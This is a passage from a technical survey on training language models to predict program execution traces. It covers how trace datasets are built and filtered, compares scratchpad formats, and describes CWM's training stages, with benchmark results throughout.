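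They therefore had a larger model, QwQ-32B, write programs under explicit constraints. Each prompt names a Python type and one of its methods, such as the text method `rstrip`. Harder prompts also require several method calls, then nested loops and conditions. In the final set, 21% of the programs have a single method call and no control flow, 14% have a shallow loop or condition, and 65% have nested ones.

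Tang and colleagues then gave the small model ten attempts at each example and kept the examples it got right three times or fewer, which cut the set from 393,000 to 119,358. This rule removes easy examples but sets no upper limit on difficulty, since it keeps even examples the model failed all ten times.

Controlling the difficulty of programs tends to make them less realistic. The ExecVerify programs average ten lines, nearly half deal with text, and few use libraries. A random generator, like the one Zaremba and Sutskever used in 2014, gives even more control. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) samples and runs new programs throughout training. It builds some of them backwards from a situation the model needs to practise, such as a particular arrangement of unfinished function calls. This provides an unlimited supply of programs, but the generator's design limits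 their variety.

Other recent pipelines rely mainly on published code. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called Execution Tuning, which starts from Python functions. Their inputs came from a language model and from fuzzing, which generates many inputs automatically, partly at random. *CWM* did the same on a far larger scale and added contest solutions and whole repositories, the folders that hold a software project and its history. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) started from whole files in 14 languages.

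| Pipeline | Programs | Inputs | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeExecutor, Liu and colleagues | Mutated contest submissions | Constants in the code | 2.8 million programs |
| Execution Tuning, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | Python functions | Llama 3 8B and fuzzing | About 300,000 functions, over 1.5 million runs |
| *CWM*, functions | Python functions | Llama 3 70B and fuzzing | Over 120 million functions |
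| *CWM*, contests | Solutions by Llama 3.1 70B | The contests' own tests | 33,000 solutions, 70,000 traces |
| *CWM*, repositories | Python projects | The projects' unit tests | About 70,000 project versions |
| CodeAlchemy, Gupta and colleagues | Files in 14 languages | Tests by a language model | 1.3 million code and trace pairs |
| ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues | Programs by QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B, then mutation | 119,358 examples |

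### Making the code run

A single function is fairly easy to run if the collector keeps its imports and helper functions, as Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did. They allowed common libraries such as pandas. A repository is harder to run because it may need particular versions of many packages. *CWM* built each repository inside a container, an isolated environment that starts in the same state every time and keeps unknown code away from the rest of the machine.

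The team built the containers in two ways. In the first, a language model reads the project's documentation and installs what the project needs until a good share of the tests pass. McMilin notes that this can be slow and costly, and that instructions written for people are often out of date. The second method reuses the project's continuous integration scripts, which GitHub runs automatically to build and test each change. Developers keep these scripts accurate because a broken one blocks their work. The team ran the scripts on its own machines and saved the container in which the tests ran. Together, the two methods produced over 35,000 containers. Three public collections of runnable coding tasks that McMilin lists for comparison cover only 11, 10 and 128 repositories.

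Gupta and colleagues adapted the programs instead, using a language model to rewrite 4 million files so that each would run predictably and use only popular libraries. They installed the packages in an isolated sandbox. The final dataset covers 5,430 libraries. Because the traces come from rewritten programs, they are less direct evidence of how published code behaves than traces of the originals would be.

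### Supplying inputs

An input can run without error and still reveal little about the program. One function from *ExecVerify* goes through a text one character at a time, with separate branches for letters, digits and other characters. Its original input, " hello world ", contains no digits, so the digit branch never runs. The mutated input "E2NC97aoEt" reaches that branch but contains only letters and digits, so it misses the branch for other characters. The training data needs both traces to cover all three branches.

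Armengol-Estapé and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write tests for each function and used fuzzing to reach more of the code. This produced an average of six inputs per function. They filtered the inputs using line coverage (the share of a function's lines that run) and how similar the tests were to each other. Full line coverage can still miss some behavior. If an "if" has no "else", one input that meets the condition covers every line, but its trace doesn't show what happens when the condition fails.

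For repositories, McMilin recommends using the projects' own unit tests. Fuzzing can take a long time to find interesting inputs, and developers have already written tests that reach much of the code.

Execution Tuning discards inputs that cause a crash. This keeps the data clean but leaves out programs that fail, and its developers suggest adding exceptions (Python's runtime errors) to future datasets. The tracer in *CWM* records exceptions, and the team deliberately kept a balance of correct and incorrect contest solutions.

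### Recording the run

Python has a built-in tool for recording, `sys.settrace`. The programmer gives it a function, and the interpreter calls that function whenever something happens in the run, such as a call, a new line, a return or an exception. A minimal recorder for the doubling function is short:

```
import sys

def record(frame, event, argument):
    print(event, frame.f_lineno, frame.f_locals)
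    return record

sys.settrace(record)
f(6)
sys.settrace(None)
```

When the run first reaches the "while" line, this prints `line 4 {'number': 6, 'rounds': 2}`. Python reports a line just before executing it, so the state after a line appears only with the next event. A collector who overlooks this will pair every line with the wrong state.

Meta's team put its tracer in `conftest.py`, a file that the testing tool pytest loads automatically, because editing every test in thousands of repositories would be impractical. A single test can trigger a long chain of function calls, so the team split the recordings into separate traces for individual functions. They sometimes left a called function's steps in its caller's trace, choosing at random, so that the model would see both arrangements.

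Print statements are an alternative that works in almost any language. The model that rewrote files for *CodeAlchemy* also inserted 15 to 25 of them per file to report branches, loops, changes to variables and other events. Their output goes to the error stream, separate from the program's normal output. Print statements avoid the need for a separate tracer for each of the 14 languages, but they record only selected moments. They also require a check that the added code does not change the program. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which adds print statements to accepted contest solutions, lets the language model insert them but not alter, delete or reorder any of the original code.

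### What the recorder misses

Much of Python's standard library is written in C, which a Python tracer cannot follow line by line. A call such as `text.find(",")` therefore appears as a single step, showing the result but not how it was computed. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also left out the inner steps of imported Python modules, but followed helper functions defined in the same file. C code sometimes calls Python code in turn, as when a built-in sorting routine uses a small Python function to compare items. Tracing such calls would produce lines with no visible caller, so the researchers switched tracing off for them.

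Recorded local variables can also leave out a loop's position. Suppose a Python program loops over the letters "a", "b" and "a". Every recorded variable may be the same on the first and third passes, but the loop continues after the first and ends after the third. Python keeps its position in the sequence in an iterator, which is not among the local variables. A model that can read the whole trace can count the passes, but a model that sees only the current state cannot tell the first from the third.

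Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fixed this by reading the iterators from the interpreter's internal stack and adding a pass count to each state. They later found that their tracer mishandled nested "for" loops. To test on MBPP, they had to rewrite those loops as "while" loops, which can use ordinary variables as counters. The fault had almost no effect on CRUXEval, where nested "for" loops rarely run.

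Other effects fall outside the local variables. *CWM* leaves out global variables, which functions can share, and external side effects such as changes to files. If a line adds 1 to a global counter, the trace shows no change. When a later line copies the counter into a local variable, the trace shows a value that cannot be derived from the earlier steps. Execution Tuning records global variables, which solves part of the problem but makes the states longer.

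### Discarding bad runs

Some programs give different traces for the same input because they use random numbers or the time of day. Ordinary objects can also cause this, because Python's default description of an object includes its memory address. A model trained on such traces has to predict values that the code does not determine.

Gupta and colleagues ran each file three times with identical seeds, the starting numbers for random generators, and removed files whose traces were empty or inconsistent. They report a loss of about 75%, but the 1.3 million pairs they kept are about a third of the original 4 million files, so the percentage is either approximate or calculated from a different total. The figure also does not measure how common randomness is in code, because it includes files that produced no trace.

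A program can produce the same output on repeated runs even when that output can't practically be predicted from its code. With a fixed seed, a random generator produces the same numbers every time, but working them out by hand would take an enormous amount of arithmetic. A program that prints the date also passes the check if all three runs happen on the same day. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter their test set, TraceEval, removing programs that use seeded random numbers or cryptographic hashes, or that depend on outside conditions. They don't describe a similar filter for the training data.

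Filtering programs with a list of forbidden words takes less work. Tang and colleagues did this to build a test set from code that relies on libraries, excluding programs that mention random generators, files or databases. Such a list can easily miss a source of variation, and theirs has no entry for the clock.

Long traces are another common reason to discard a run. *CWM* drops contest traces with more than 10,000 line events or more than 1 MB of data, and *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses the same limits. Of Meta's 262,000 contest solutions, 33,000 remained, about one in eight. Even these limits are generous, because a trace with 10,000 events would have about 13 tokens per event in CWM's window of 131,000 tokens. CodeExecutor's limit was much tighter, at 1,024 tokens for the whole trace.

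Such filters skew the training data towards short runs, although written states should help most on long ones. Gupta and colleagues tried to control length in advance by asking for tests that print 10,000 to 15,000 characters of trace. This wastes fewer runs, but the data still lacks long ones.

### Removing overlap with the tests

If a test program or a close copy of it is in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill at emulation. Mutation increases this risk, because a random split could put a program in the training set and a close copy in the test set. Liu and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by contest problem. They tested CodeExecutor on 19,541 unmutated programs for 39 problems that were not in its training data.

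Data from other sources has to be checked for near-copies of benchmark problems. Tang and colleagues used a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They compared every training example with every benchmark problem and found no pair above their similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They also inspected the closest pairs by hand. Such a high threshold catches copies and light rewordings, but it could miss two functions that perform the same computation with different-looking code.

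Repositories need a broader exclusion rule because many files and versions of a project share code. When Meta's team collected records of software agents at work, it excluded all repositories used in SWE-bench and all copies other developers had made of them.

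## Choosing how to write down the program state

Once a tool has recorded a run, developers must decide how the model should write it. The model can repeat every variable at each step or give only the ones that changed, and it can keep earlier states in its context or discard them. Each step can cover one line of code, a smaller operation, or several lines. The model can also explain the run in ordinary language. These choices affect how long a run the model can follow, how often it gets the result right, and how easily a checker can find its mistakes.

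### One function in six formats

*CWM* uses a small function like this one as an example:

```
def grow(a, b):
    y = a                  # start from the first input
    for i in range(b):     # make b passes, counting from 0
        y += y * i
    return y
```

For the inputs 5 and 3, y starts at 5 and the loop runs three times, with i equal to 0, 1 and 2. Each pass adds y times i to y, so y stays at 5, then becomes 10, then 30.

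The full scratchpad of Nye and colleagues repeats every variable after every line, while a compact scratchpad lists only the variables that changed. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, used the compact notation to annotate programs for a model to read. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues then trained models to write it.

| Line executed | Full scratchpad | Compact scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
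| `y = a` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 5 | y = 5 |
| `for i in range(b)` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 5, i = 0 | i = 0 |
| `y += y * i` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 5, i = 0 | no change |
| `for i in range(b)` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 5, i = 1 | i = 1 |
| `y += y * i` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 10, i = 1 | y = 10 |
| `for i in range(b)` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 10, i = 2 | i = 2 |
| `y += y * i` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 30, i = 2 | y = 30 |
| `for i in range(b)` | a = 5, b = 3, y = 30, i = 2 | no change |
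| `return y` | output = 30 | output = 30 |

The full version contains 31 values before the output, and the compact version contains six. However, a model using a compact scratchpad may have to look hundreds of rows back for the current value of `a`, which a full scratchpad always has one row up.

A dynamic scratchpad has no history. The model receives the program and one state, and writes the next state. On the third pass through the loop, one step looks like this:

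```
before:  next line "y += y * i"          a = 5, b = 3, y = 10, i = 2, pass 3
after:   next line "for i in range(b)"   a = 5, b = 3, y = 30, i = 2, pass 3
```

The surrounding software throws away the first state and gives the model the second one, together with the program. Each state must therefore contain everything that affects the rest of the run. This is why Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added the pass count, which a model could work out if it saw the earlier states.

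The fourth format breaks lines into smaller steps. Before Python runs a program, it translates each line into simpler instructions called bytecode. These instructions keep temporary values on a stack, a pile where values go on and come off at the top. On the third pass, `y += y * i` becomes six instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards | y |
|---|---|---|
| Load y | 10 | 10 |
| Load y | 10, 10 | 10 |
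| Load i | 10, 10, 2 | 10 |
| Multiply | 10, 20 | 10 |
| Add | 30 | 10 |
| Store in y | empty | 30 |

The table leaves out the loop's iterator, which stays at the bottom of the stack. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues combined bytecode with the dynamic scratchpad, so their model updates a single state that includes the variables, the stack and the position in the code. The model's input also contains the original source lines as comments.

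CWM's format is close to a compact scratchpad, but it names every variable and writes two dots for any value that has not changed. Each state shows the variables just before a line runs. The end of the example looks like this, with words in place of the model's special markers:

| Event | Variables or value | Line |
|---|---|---|
| New line | `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": "2"}` | `y += y * i` |
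| New line | `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "30", "i": ".."}` | `for i in range(b):` |
| New line | `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": ".."}` | `return y` |
| Return | `"30"` | `return y` |

The model's vocabulary reserves eight tokens for traces. Four mark the type of event: entering a function, reaching a new line, returning, or raising an exception. The other four mark where the program, the steps, the source lines, and the returned values begin or end.

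The last format is a rationale, an explanation in ordinary language. For this run, it might be: "Each pass multiplies y by one more than i. Since i is 0, 1 and 2, the loop multiplies 5 by 1, 2 and 3, and the function returns 30." Unlike the other formats, this explains what the loop achieves, but it omits the fact that y was 10 after the second pass.

### What the formats cost

Suppose a loop runs 100 times, contains three lines and uses five variables, and each variable takes 10 tokens to write. A full scratchpad needs 100 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 15,000 tokens for the states. If each line changes one variable, a compact scratchpad needs 3,000. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the difference in computation is even larger, at about 112 million pairs of tokens for the full scratchpad and 4.5 million for the compact one.

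With a dynamic scratchpad, the model still writes 15,000 tokens, since it produces all five variables at every step. But at any moment its context contains only the program, one state of 50 tokens and the part of the next state written so far. A longer run therefore doesn't require a larger context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Compact notation helps less when a single variable is large. If a line adds one item to a list of a thousand, the whole list counts as changed, and the model must write it all out again. The notation also doesn't shorten the copied source lines. In *CWM*, the average state on CRUXEval takes 11.7 tokens and the average source line takes 11.2, so about half of the trace is code the model was already given.

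At that rate, a window of 131,000 tokens holds fewer than 6,000 steps. Developers often set a much lower limit to save computation. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gave CWM about 8,000 tokens per run and had it execute functions from HumanEval. CWM gave a wrong output in 4.5% of runs and ran out of tokens in another 4.1%, nearly half of all failures. On the shorter functions of CRUXEval, only 0.8% of runs hit the limit.

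The context window limits even a model that predicts accurately. The model in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* predicted every token correctly on a set of human-written test programs in a restricted language called MicroPy, but this result holds only within a window of fixed size.

### Comparing the formats

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared the formats most directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on each format, with similar settings and up to 8,192 tokens of context, against 512 in the original scratchpad experiments. They tested the resulting models on CRUXEval and on the MBPP functions that contain nested loops, whose runs are about seven times as long.

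In the table, "output" is outcome accuracy and "all steps" is process accuracy. The number of steps is an average over the runs that the model got right.

| Format | CRUXEval: output | All steps | Steps | MBPP: output | All steps | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 49.3% | – | 1 | 47.3% | – | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 75.5% | 10.8 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 76.6% | 11.8 | 77.4% | 76.3% | 73.9 |
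| Compact, following function calls | – | – | – | 80.6% | 74.2% | 73.9 |
| Dynamic, one line | 73.3% | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.8 |
| Dynamic, one bytecode instruction | 73.5% | 73.5% | 38.8 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 351.3 |

Writing out every step beat direct prediction by at least 24 points on CRUXEval and 17 on MBPP, whatever the format. Fine-tuning on outputs alone also helped, since the same Llama model scored 37.8% on CRUXEval without it. GPT-4 scored 82% with an ordinary chain of thought and no special training.

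The full and compact scratchpads score almost equally on CRUXEval, where a typical run has about ten steps. On MBPP, the compact one scores 13 points higher. The runs that the full scratchpad got right were shorter, averaging 58 steps against 74, which suggests that it failed mostly on long runs. For runs that fit in the context window, the compact scratchpad is the better default of the two because it uses fewer tokens and does at least as well.

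Smaller differences on MBPP mean little because the test has slightly fewer than 100 functions, so each is worth about one percentage point. Extending the compact scratchpad to trace the other functions a program calls raised outcome accuracy by about three functions but lowered process accuracy by two. At least part of the apparent gain therefore came from faulty traces that ended in the right answer.

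On CRUXEval, about one in 25 right outputs with the compact scratchpad came with a mistake in the trace, compared with none with the dynamic scratchpad. This is probably because a wrong value in a dynamic scratchpad permanently replaces the right one, while a model with a history may still use the correct value from an earlier step. The dynamic format loses some right answers this way, but when it does produce one, a user can have more confidence in the steps.

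### Why strings favor a history

The dynamic scratchpad scores about five points lower than the full one on CRUXEval, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of this gap to text handling. Many CRUXEval functions process a string one character at a time. A language model's tokens often combine several characters, and the same letters can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text.

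Suppose a loop has reached the seventh letter of "strawberry". A model with a history can use the previous letter, "b", to find the "e" that comes after it. A dynamic model gets only the whole word and the number 7, so it has to count from the beginning on every pass. Lists cause less trouble because commas separate their items.

Other string errors occurred in every format. For example, models sometimes got the result of `istitle()` wrong, a built-in Python method that checks whether the words in a text are capitalised like a title. The original Llama model had the same weakness.

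### Steps smaller than a line

Tracing bytecode instead of source lines makes each step easier to predict but requires almost five times as many steps. After training, the model predicted 98.8% of single bytecode states correctly, compared with 96.3% for single lines. The two effects cancel out on CRUXEval, where the dynamic models score 73.5% with bytecode and 73.3% with lines. On MBPP, bytecode scores five points higher than lines and has the highest process accuracy of all the formats.

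Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work in each benchmark. An MBPP line often combines several calculations, which bytecode separates. The hard part of a CRUXEval line is usually a call to a built-in string method, which remains a single step in bytecode.

An example from *CWM* shows what can go wrong when a line contains too much. A function begins with this line:

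```
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

For the text "hosu" and the value "o", the correct result is 0. CWM had to give the result in one step of its trace and wrote 1, which made the final output wrong too. When the same model reasoned in ordinary language, it found that the position of "o" is 1, the length is 4, and a third of the length rounds down to 1, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0.

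Developers can get a similar effect without bytecode by rewriting the program. Rahmani split nested expressions into several lines with temporary variables, and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters. This raised CWM's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.4% on CRUXEval and from 91.4% to 92% on HumanEval. These gains are upper limits, because Rahmani rewrote only the programs that CWM had got wrong, so the rewriting could not introduce new errors. The loops also lengthen the trace, so some runs no longer fit.

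High scores for predicting variables in bytecode can be misleading, because most instructions don't change the variables. The untrained Llama model predicted the variables correctly after 80.4% of instructions, but it predicted the stack, where the calculation happens, correctly only 5.8% of the time.

### Long runs

Programs in CRUXEval and MBPP rarely take more than 100 steps to run. To test longer runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used three functions whose number of steps depends on the input. The Collatz function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the repetitions needed to reach 1. The counter function counts up to its input using four true-or-false variables as binary digits, returning to zero after 15. The third computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two.

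They ran the first two on nine inputs between 4 and 3,038, and Fibonacci on the five smallest. They also renamed every function "f" so the models could not guess the answer from a familiar name.

| Format | Collatz | Counter | Fibonacci | Longest correct run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 | – |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 88 steps |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 479 steps |
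| Dynamic, one line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 14,055 steps |

The longest run was the counter with the input 3,038, for which the dynamic model predicted 14,055 states in a row without a mistake. A history of that many states would not fit in a window of 8,192 tokens. Even the input 457 takes 2,118 steps, which leaves fewer than four tokens per step.

Besides saving room in the context window, a dynamic model probably has another advantage. When a model keeps the history, the thousandth step comes after far more text than the tenth, and perhaps more than any training example contained. A dynamic model's input at each step is only the program and one short state, so it can stay correct on runs longer than any in its training data, as long as the values themselves resemble those in training.

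However, the evidence comes from only 23 runs across three functions. On Fibonacci, the compact scratchpad did just as well as the dynamic one, including on a run of 414 steps. The counter's four variables have only 16 possible combinations, so the model repeats the same few steps, apart from the growing pass number. A long program with varied steps would be a harder test.

The dynamic model failed on the input 2,620 for both Collatz and the counter but succeeded on 3,038. Length alone does not explain those failures, and the format gives the model no way to recover from a wrong state.

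Direct prediction could in principle have solved the counter at any length, since the output depends only on the remainder when the input is divided by 16. The model did not learn this shortcut and got one of nine inputs right.

### Skipping steps

Much of a long trace doesn't interest the user, and some steps are easy to predict together. Because a dynamic scratchpad holds a single state, the model can learn to skip steps and predict the state several lines later. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version that predicts the state n lines ahead, for any n from 1 to 10.

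The model then needs a way to choose the jump. They used its confidence, measured by the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(n) = −log P(predicted state after n lines | program, current state)

A lower score means more confidence. A prediction with a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one with 60% scores 0.51. At each point, the system takes the jump with the lowest score. Confidence and accuracy both fell as the jumps grew longer, so the score is informative on average. The most confident prediction was often not the next line.

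| Dynamic scratchpad | CRUXEval | Steps | MBPP | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.8 |
| Up to 10 lines, chosen by confidence | 60.8% | 2.9 | 43.0% | 15.4 |
| Up to 10 lines, best path | 70.3% | 1.8 | 59.1% | 7.8 |
| One instruction | 73.5% | 38.8 | 78.5% | 351.3 |
| Up to 10 instructions, chosen by confidence | 62.5% | 22.4 | 65.6% | 139.8 |
| Up to 10 instructions, best path | 73.5% | 4.8 | 88.2% | 35 |

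Choosing by confidence cut the number of steps on CRUXEval by about two thirds but lowered accuracy by 12 points. On MBPP, jumping over lines did worse than predicting the output directly, which scored 47.3%. This fits the argument about depth, since a jump skips writing the states in between.

The step counts also understate how much computation the method uses. To compare ten jumps, the system generates ten candidate states and discards nine. On CRUXEval, it makes about 29 predictions per run, compared with eight for the model that never skips. The method therefore doesn't save computation, though it may save time because the ten predictions can run in parallel.

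The rows marked "best path" show what a perfect choice of jumps would achieve. They come from a search with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The search used the real execution to rule out wrong predictions, so it needs an interpreter. On MBPP, perfect choices with bytecode would have reached 88.2%, the highest of any format. The model could often make a correct jump but could not identify which jump was correct.

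Results on long runs were just as uneven. On Collatz, choosing by confidence solved eight of nine inputs, the same number as going line by line, in 39% as many steps. On the counter, it solved only one, although the search found a correct path for all nine.

Another option is to let the user choose which states the model predicts. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to the commands of a debugger, a tool programmers use to pause and inspect a program. If the next line is `total = tax(price)`, "step into" makes the model predict the first state inside the function `tax`, while "step over" makes it predict the state after the whole line has finished. "Step return" jumps to the end of the current function, and a breakpoint jumps to the next time the program reaches a particular line. With "continue", the model predicts only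 whether the program ends normally, ends with an error, or never ends.

To create the training data, Beck and colleagues arranged each recorded trace as a tree, with the states inside a function below the line that called it. They sampled routes through the tree, each with its own mix of commands. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state with more than 90% accuracy for each of the first four commands. The decision to skip depends on what the user wants to know, and the model does not have to estimate its own reliability.

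CWM can make a crude jump of this kind without extra training. If the prompt ends with the marker for a return instead of the marker for a new line, the model gives the function's result immediately. *CWM* reports 58.1% on CRUXEval with this method, compared with 87.7% with the full trace.

### Formatted traces and explanations

All these formats differ from the text that language models usually read and write. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that direct training on traces may therefore generalise poorly and cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities. It instead uses another language model to translate each trace into the words of a person following the code in their head, keeping the exact values from the real run.

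The use of explanations goes back at least to 2024. According to Rahmani, SemCoder, a model from that year, learned from monologues that describe in ordinary language the path a program takes and how its variables change. Also in 2024, Ni and colleagues gave models the real trace and taught them to write rationales from it. Their models explained a run that had already happened, whereas a model that emulates a program also has to predict the run.

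CWM learned from both kinds of text. Meta's team had Qwen3-32B rewrite traces as explanations, which produced 75 million examples from single functions and 110,000 from contest solutions. The team hoped knowledge in this form would carry over more easily to other tasks. An explanation can also give the purpose of a step, such as keeping a data structure in order, and cover a repetitive loop briefly.

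Explanations can be longer than traces. On CRUXEval, CWM used an average of 1,164 tokens when it reasoned in language and 497 when it wrote a full trace. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations of programs on large graphs often exceeded tens of thousands of tokens. A rationale saves tokens only if it omits details, and models that reason in language also use tokens to restate the problem and check their work.

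Explanations are harder to check than formatted traces. A program can check a formatted trace by running the code and comparing every state with the model's version, but to check an explanation this way, it would first have to work out which moment of the run each sentence describes. Developers therefore tend to check only the final output. Meta's team discarded rewritten traces whose final output was wrong, but a trace with a mistake in the middle could still pass.

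The conversion prompt in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* is meant to prevent such mistakes. It tells the writing model to give specific values, to follow the trace even where it seems wrong, and not to rely on names in the code, because a buggy function may not do what its name suggests. The explanation must end with the output as a Python value, which a program can check.

For algorithmic tasks, *Chain of Execution Supervision* also has the writing model list the intermediate states in a structured form, and a program compares them with a real run. Only the examples that pass are turned back into prose. The comparison catches errors in the middle of the run but adds a stage.

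Others have the model reason in the formatted trace itself. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) did this with examples in the prompt, and notes that such traces are easier to analyse automatically than free explanations. Eguchi and Akiba instead used fine-tuning in *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*. They built PyTracify, a Python interpreter that prints a detailed trace as it runs, and trained a model to write the same trace as its chain of thought. The model did better than others of similar size on CRUXEval-O and on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. Eguchi, Oko and colleagues published a journal version in 2026, *Transforming Language Models into Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*.

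*CWM* reports results for both styles from the same model. After fine-tuning, the model scored 87.3% on CRUXEval with traces and 83.3% with reasoning in language. After reinforcement learning, it scored 87.7% with traces and 94.3% with language. The reinforcement learning tasks rewarded reasoning in language about code and mathematics, and none required a trace. The final gap therefore reflects how much the model practiced each style as well as the merits of the styles.

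The two styles also fail on different code. Language helped with the crowded line about "hosu", because the model could divide the calculation as it liked. The trace helped with a function that repeatedly copies an item within a list as it loops, which keeps moving the other items. In language, CWM wrote out the list correctly after three passes, with a 1 in the fourth position, but then read that item as a 3. It repeated the mistake when it checked its work. In the trace, it followed every change and got the right output.

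Meta's team has tried combining the two approaches in an early prototype, where CWM first reasons about a function in natural language and then writes a trace to confirm the answer. The explanation can take whatever route suits the problem, and the trace can be checked directly against a real run.

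## Choosing the training stage and the reward

Developers can mix traces into mid-training, fine-tune an existing model on them, or use real runs to grade a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, they must also decide what to reward.

### What each stage costs and teaches

Fine-tuning is the easiest place to start because it needs only an existing model and a moderate amount of data. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* compares Qwen2.5 models trained on a standard mix of reasoning data with versions trained on the same mix plus explanations of real program runs. Adding the explanations raised the score on CRUXEval-O from 37.5% to 68.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 48.5% to 75.5% for one with 7 billion. Both versions had the same training budget, so the gain came from the kind of data. Training the 7-billion-parameter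 model took about 20 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

Mid-training uses far more data. CWM's mid-training took 5 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times the 7.4 billion in the trace dataset of Gupta and colleagues. But developers can blend traces with ordinary code and text so that the model keeps its other abilities, and every later stage starts from a model already trained on traces. Beck and colleagues saw this second benefit when they fine-tuned CWM to respond to debugger commands. Its accuracy rose quickly from the start, even though the format was new to it.

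They also trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on debugger traces only. After 150 billion tokens, the best one gave the right output for 48.0% of CRUXEval functions when it predicted the return value without the intermediate steps. CWM reached 77.9% after 50 billion tokens of fine-tuning, up from 58.1%. Traces alone can therefore teach a small model a good deal about execution, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of CWM's earlier training from the effect of its size.

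Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for each example, because the model must write several attempts at a problem before it can learn from any of them. *Self-Execution Simulation* used about two thirds of its processors only to generate attempts. But reinforcement learning can improve accuracy greatly. The paper fine-tuned the mid-trained version of CWM, then gave it a reward of 1 for each correct output and −1 for each wrong one. The model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 89.6% on programs that language models had written for LiveCodeBench problems. Before this stage, it had found the right output at least once in ten attempts for only 62.1% of the tests, so reinforcement learning did more than make it succeed more often on tests it could already sometimes get right. The CWM that Meta released, which had not practiced predicting outputs this way, scored 60.4%.

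The earlier trace data still helped after reinforcement learning. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 79.7% with earlier training on explanations of real program runs and 75.7% without it. The model with 3 billion parameters scored 66.4% with that training and 57.1% without it.

### How Meta trained CWM

*CWM* describes a four-stage training recipe. The last column gives the number of processors, which is only a rough guide to the compute each stage used because the stages lasted different lengths of time.

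| Stage | Amount of training | Longest text | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens | 8,000 tokens | 2,048 |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion tokens | 131,000 tokens | 2,048 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 billion tokens | 32,000 tokens | 256 |
| Reinforcement learning | Over 16,000 updates | 131,000 tokens | 2,560 or 4,608 |

The team added execution data during mid-training. About 30% of the mix was made for code world modeling, mainly execution traces and records of software agents. Another 40% was general code, and the remaining 30% repeated material from pretraining, which was essential for maintaining the model's scores on standard tests. The team ran small experiments to find how many times it could repeat each dataset before the model began to memorise it, and settled on one to four passes. In a trial with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to mid-training raised the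 CRUXEval-O score from 44.6% to 73.9%.

Fine-tuning taught CWM to follow instructions and to reason at length about code and mathematics. About 30% of the fine-tuning data was repeated from mid-training, so the model still saw some execution traces.

For reinforcement learning, the team used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task, eight in this case, and each attempt receives one reward at the end. Leaving out a correction for length, the algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

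advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn −1. Subtracting the average reward of −0.5 gives each success an advantage of 1.5 and each failure an advantage of −0.5. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the team later restricted the programming tasks to those the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time.

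The tasks were initially 40% software engineering, 40% competitive programming and 20% mathematics. A contest solution earned 1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. Mathematics solutions were scored the same way on their final answer, and no task gave a reward for a correct trace.

Fine-tuning can also hinder reinforcement learning. In early experiments, CWM copied the long reasoning style of its fine-tuning data and improved slowly. After the team replaced the special tokens marking the start and end of reasoning with plain-text tags, CWM's answers became shorter and more varied, and its final performance improved significantly.

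### Traces against language in CWM

Meta's team had CWM predict outputs on CRUXEval-O in four ways, before and after reinforcement learning, and the comparison shows the effect of this recipe.

| How CWM answers | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output at once, ordinary prompt | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Output at once, trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
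| Reasoning in language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

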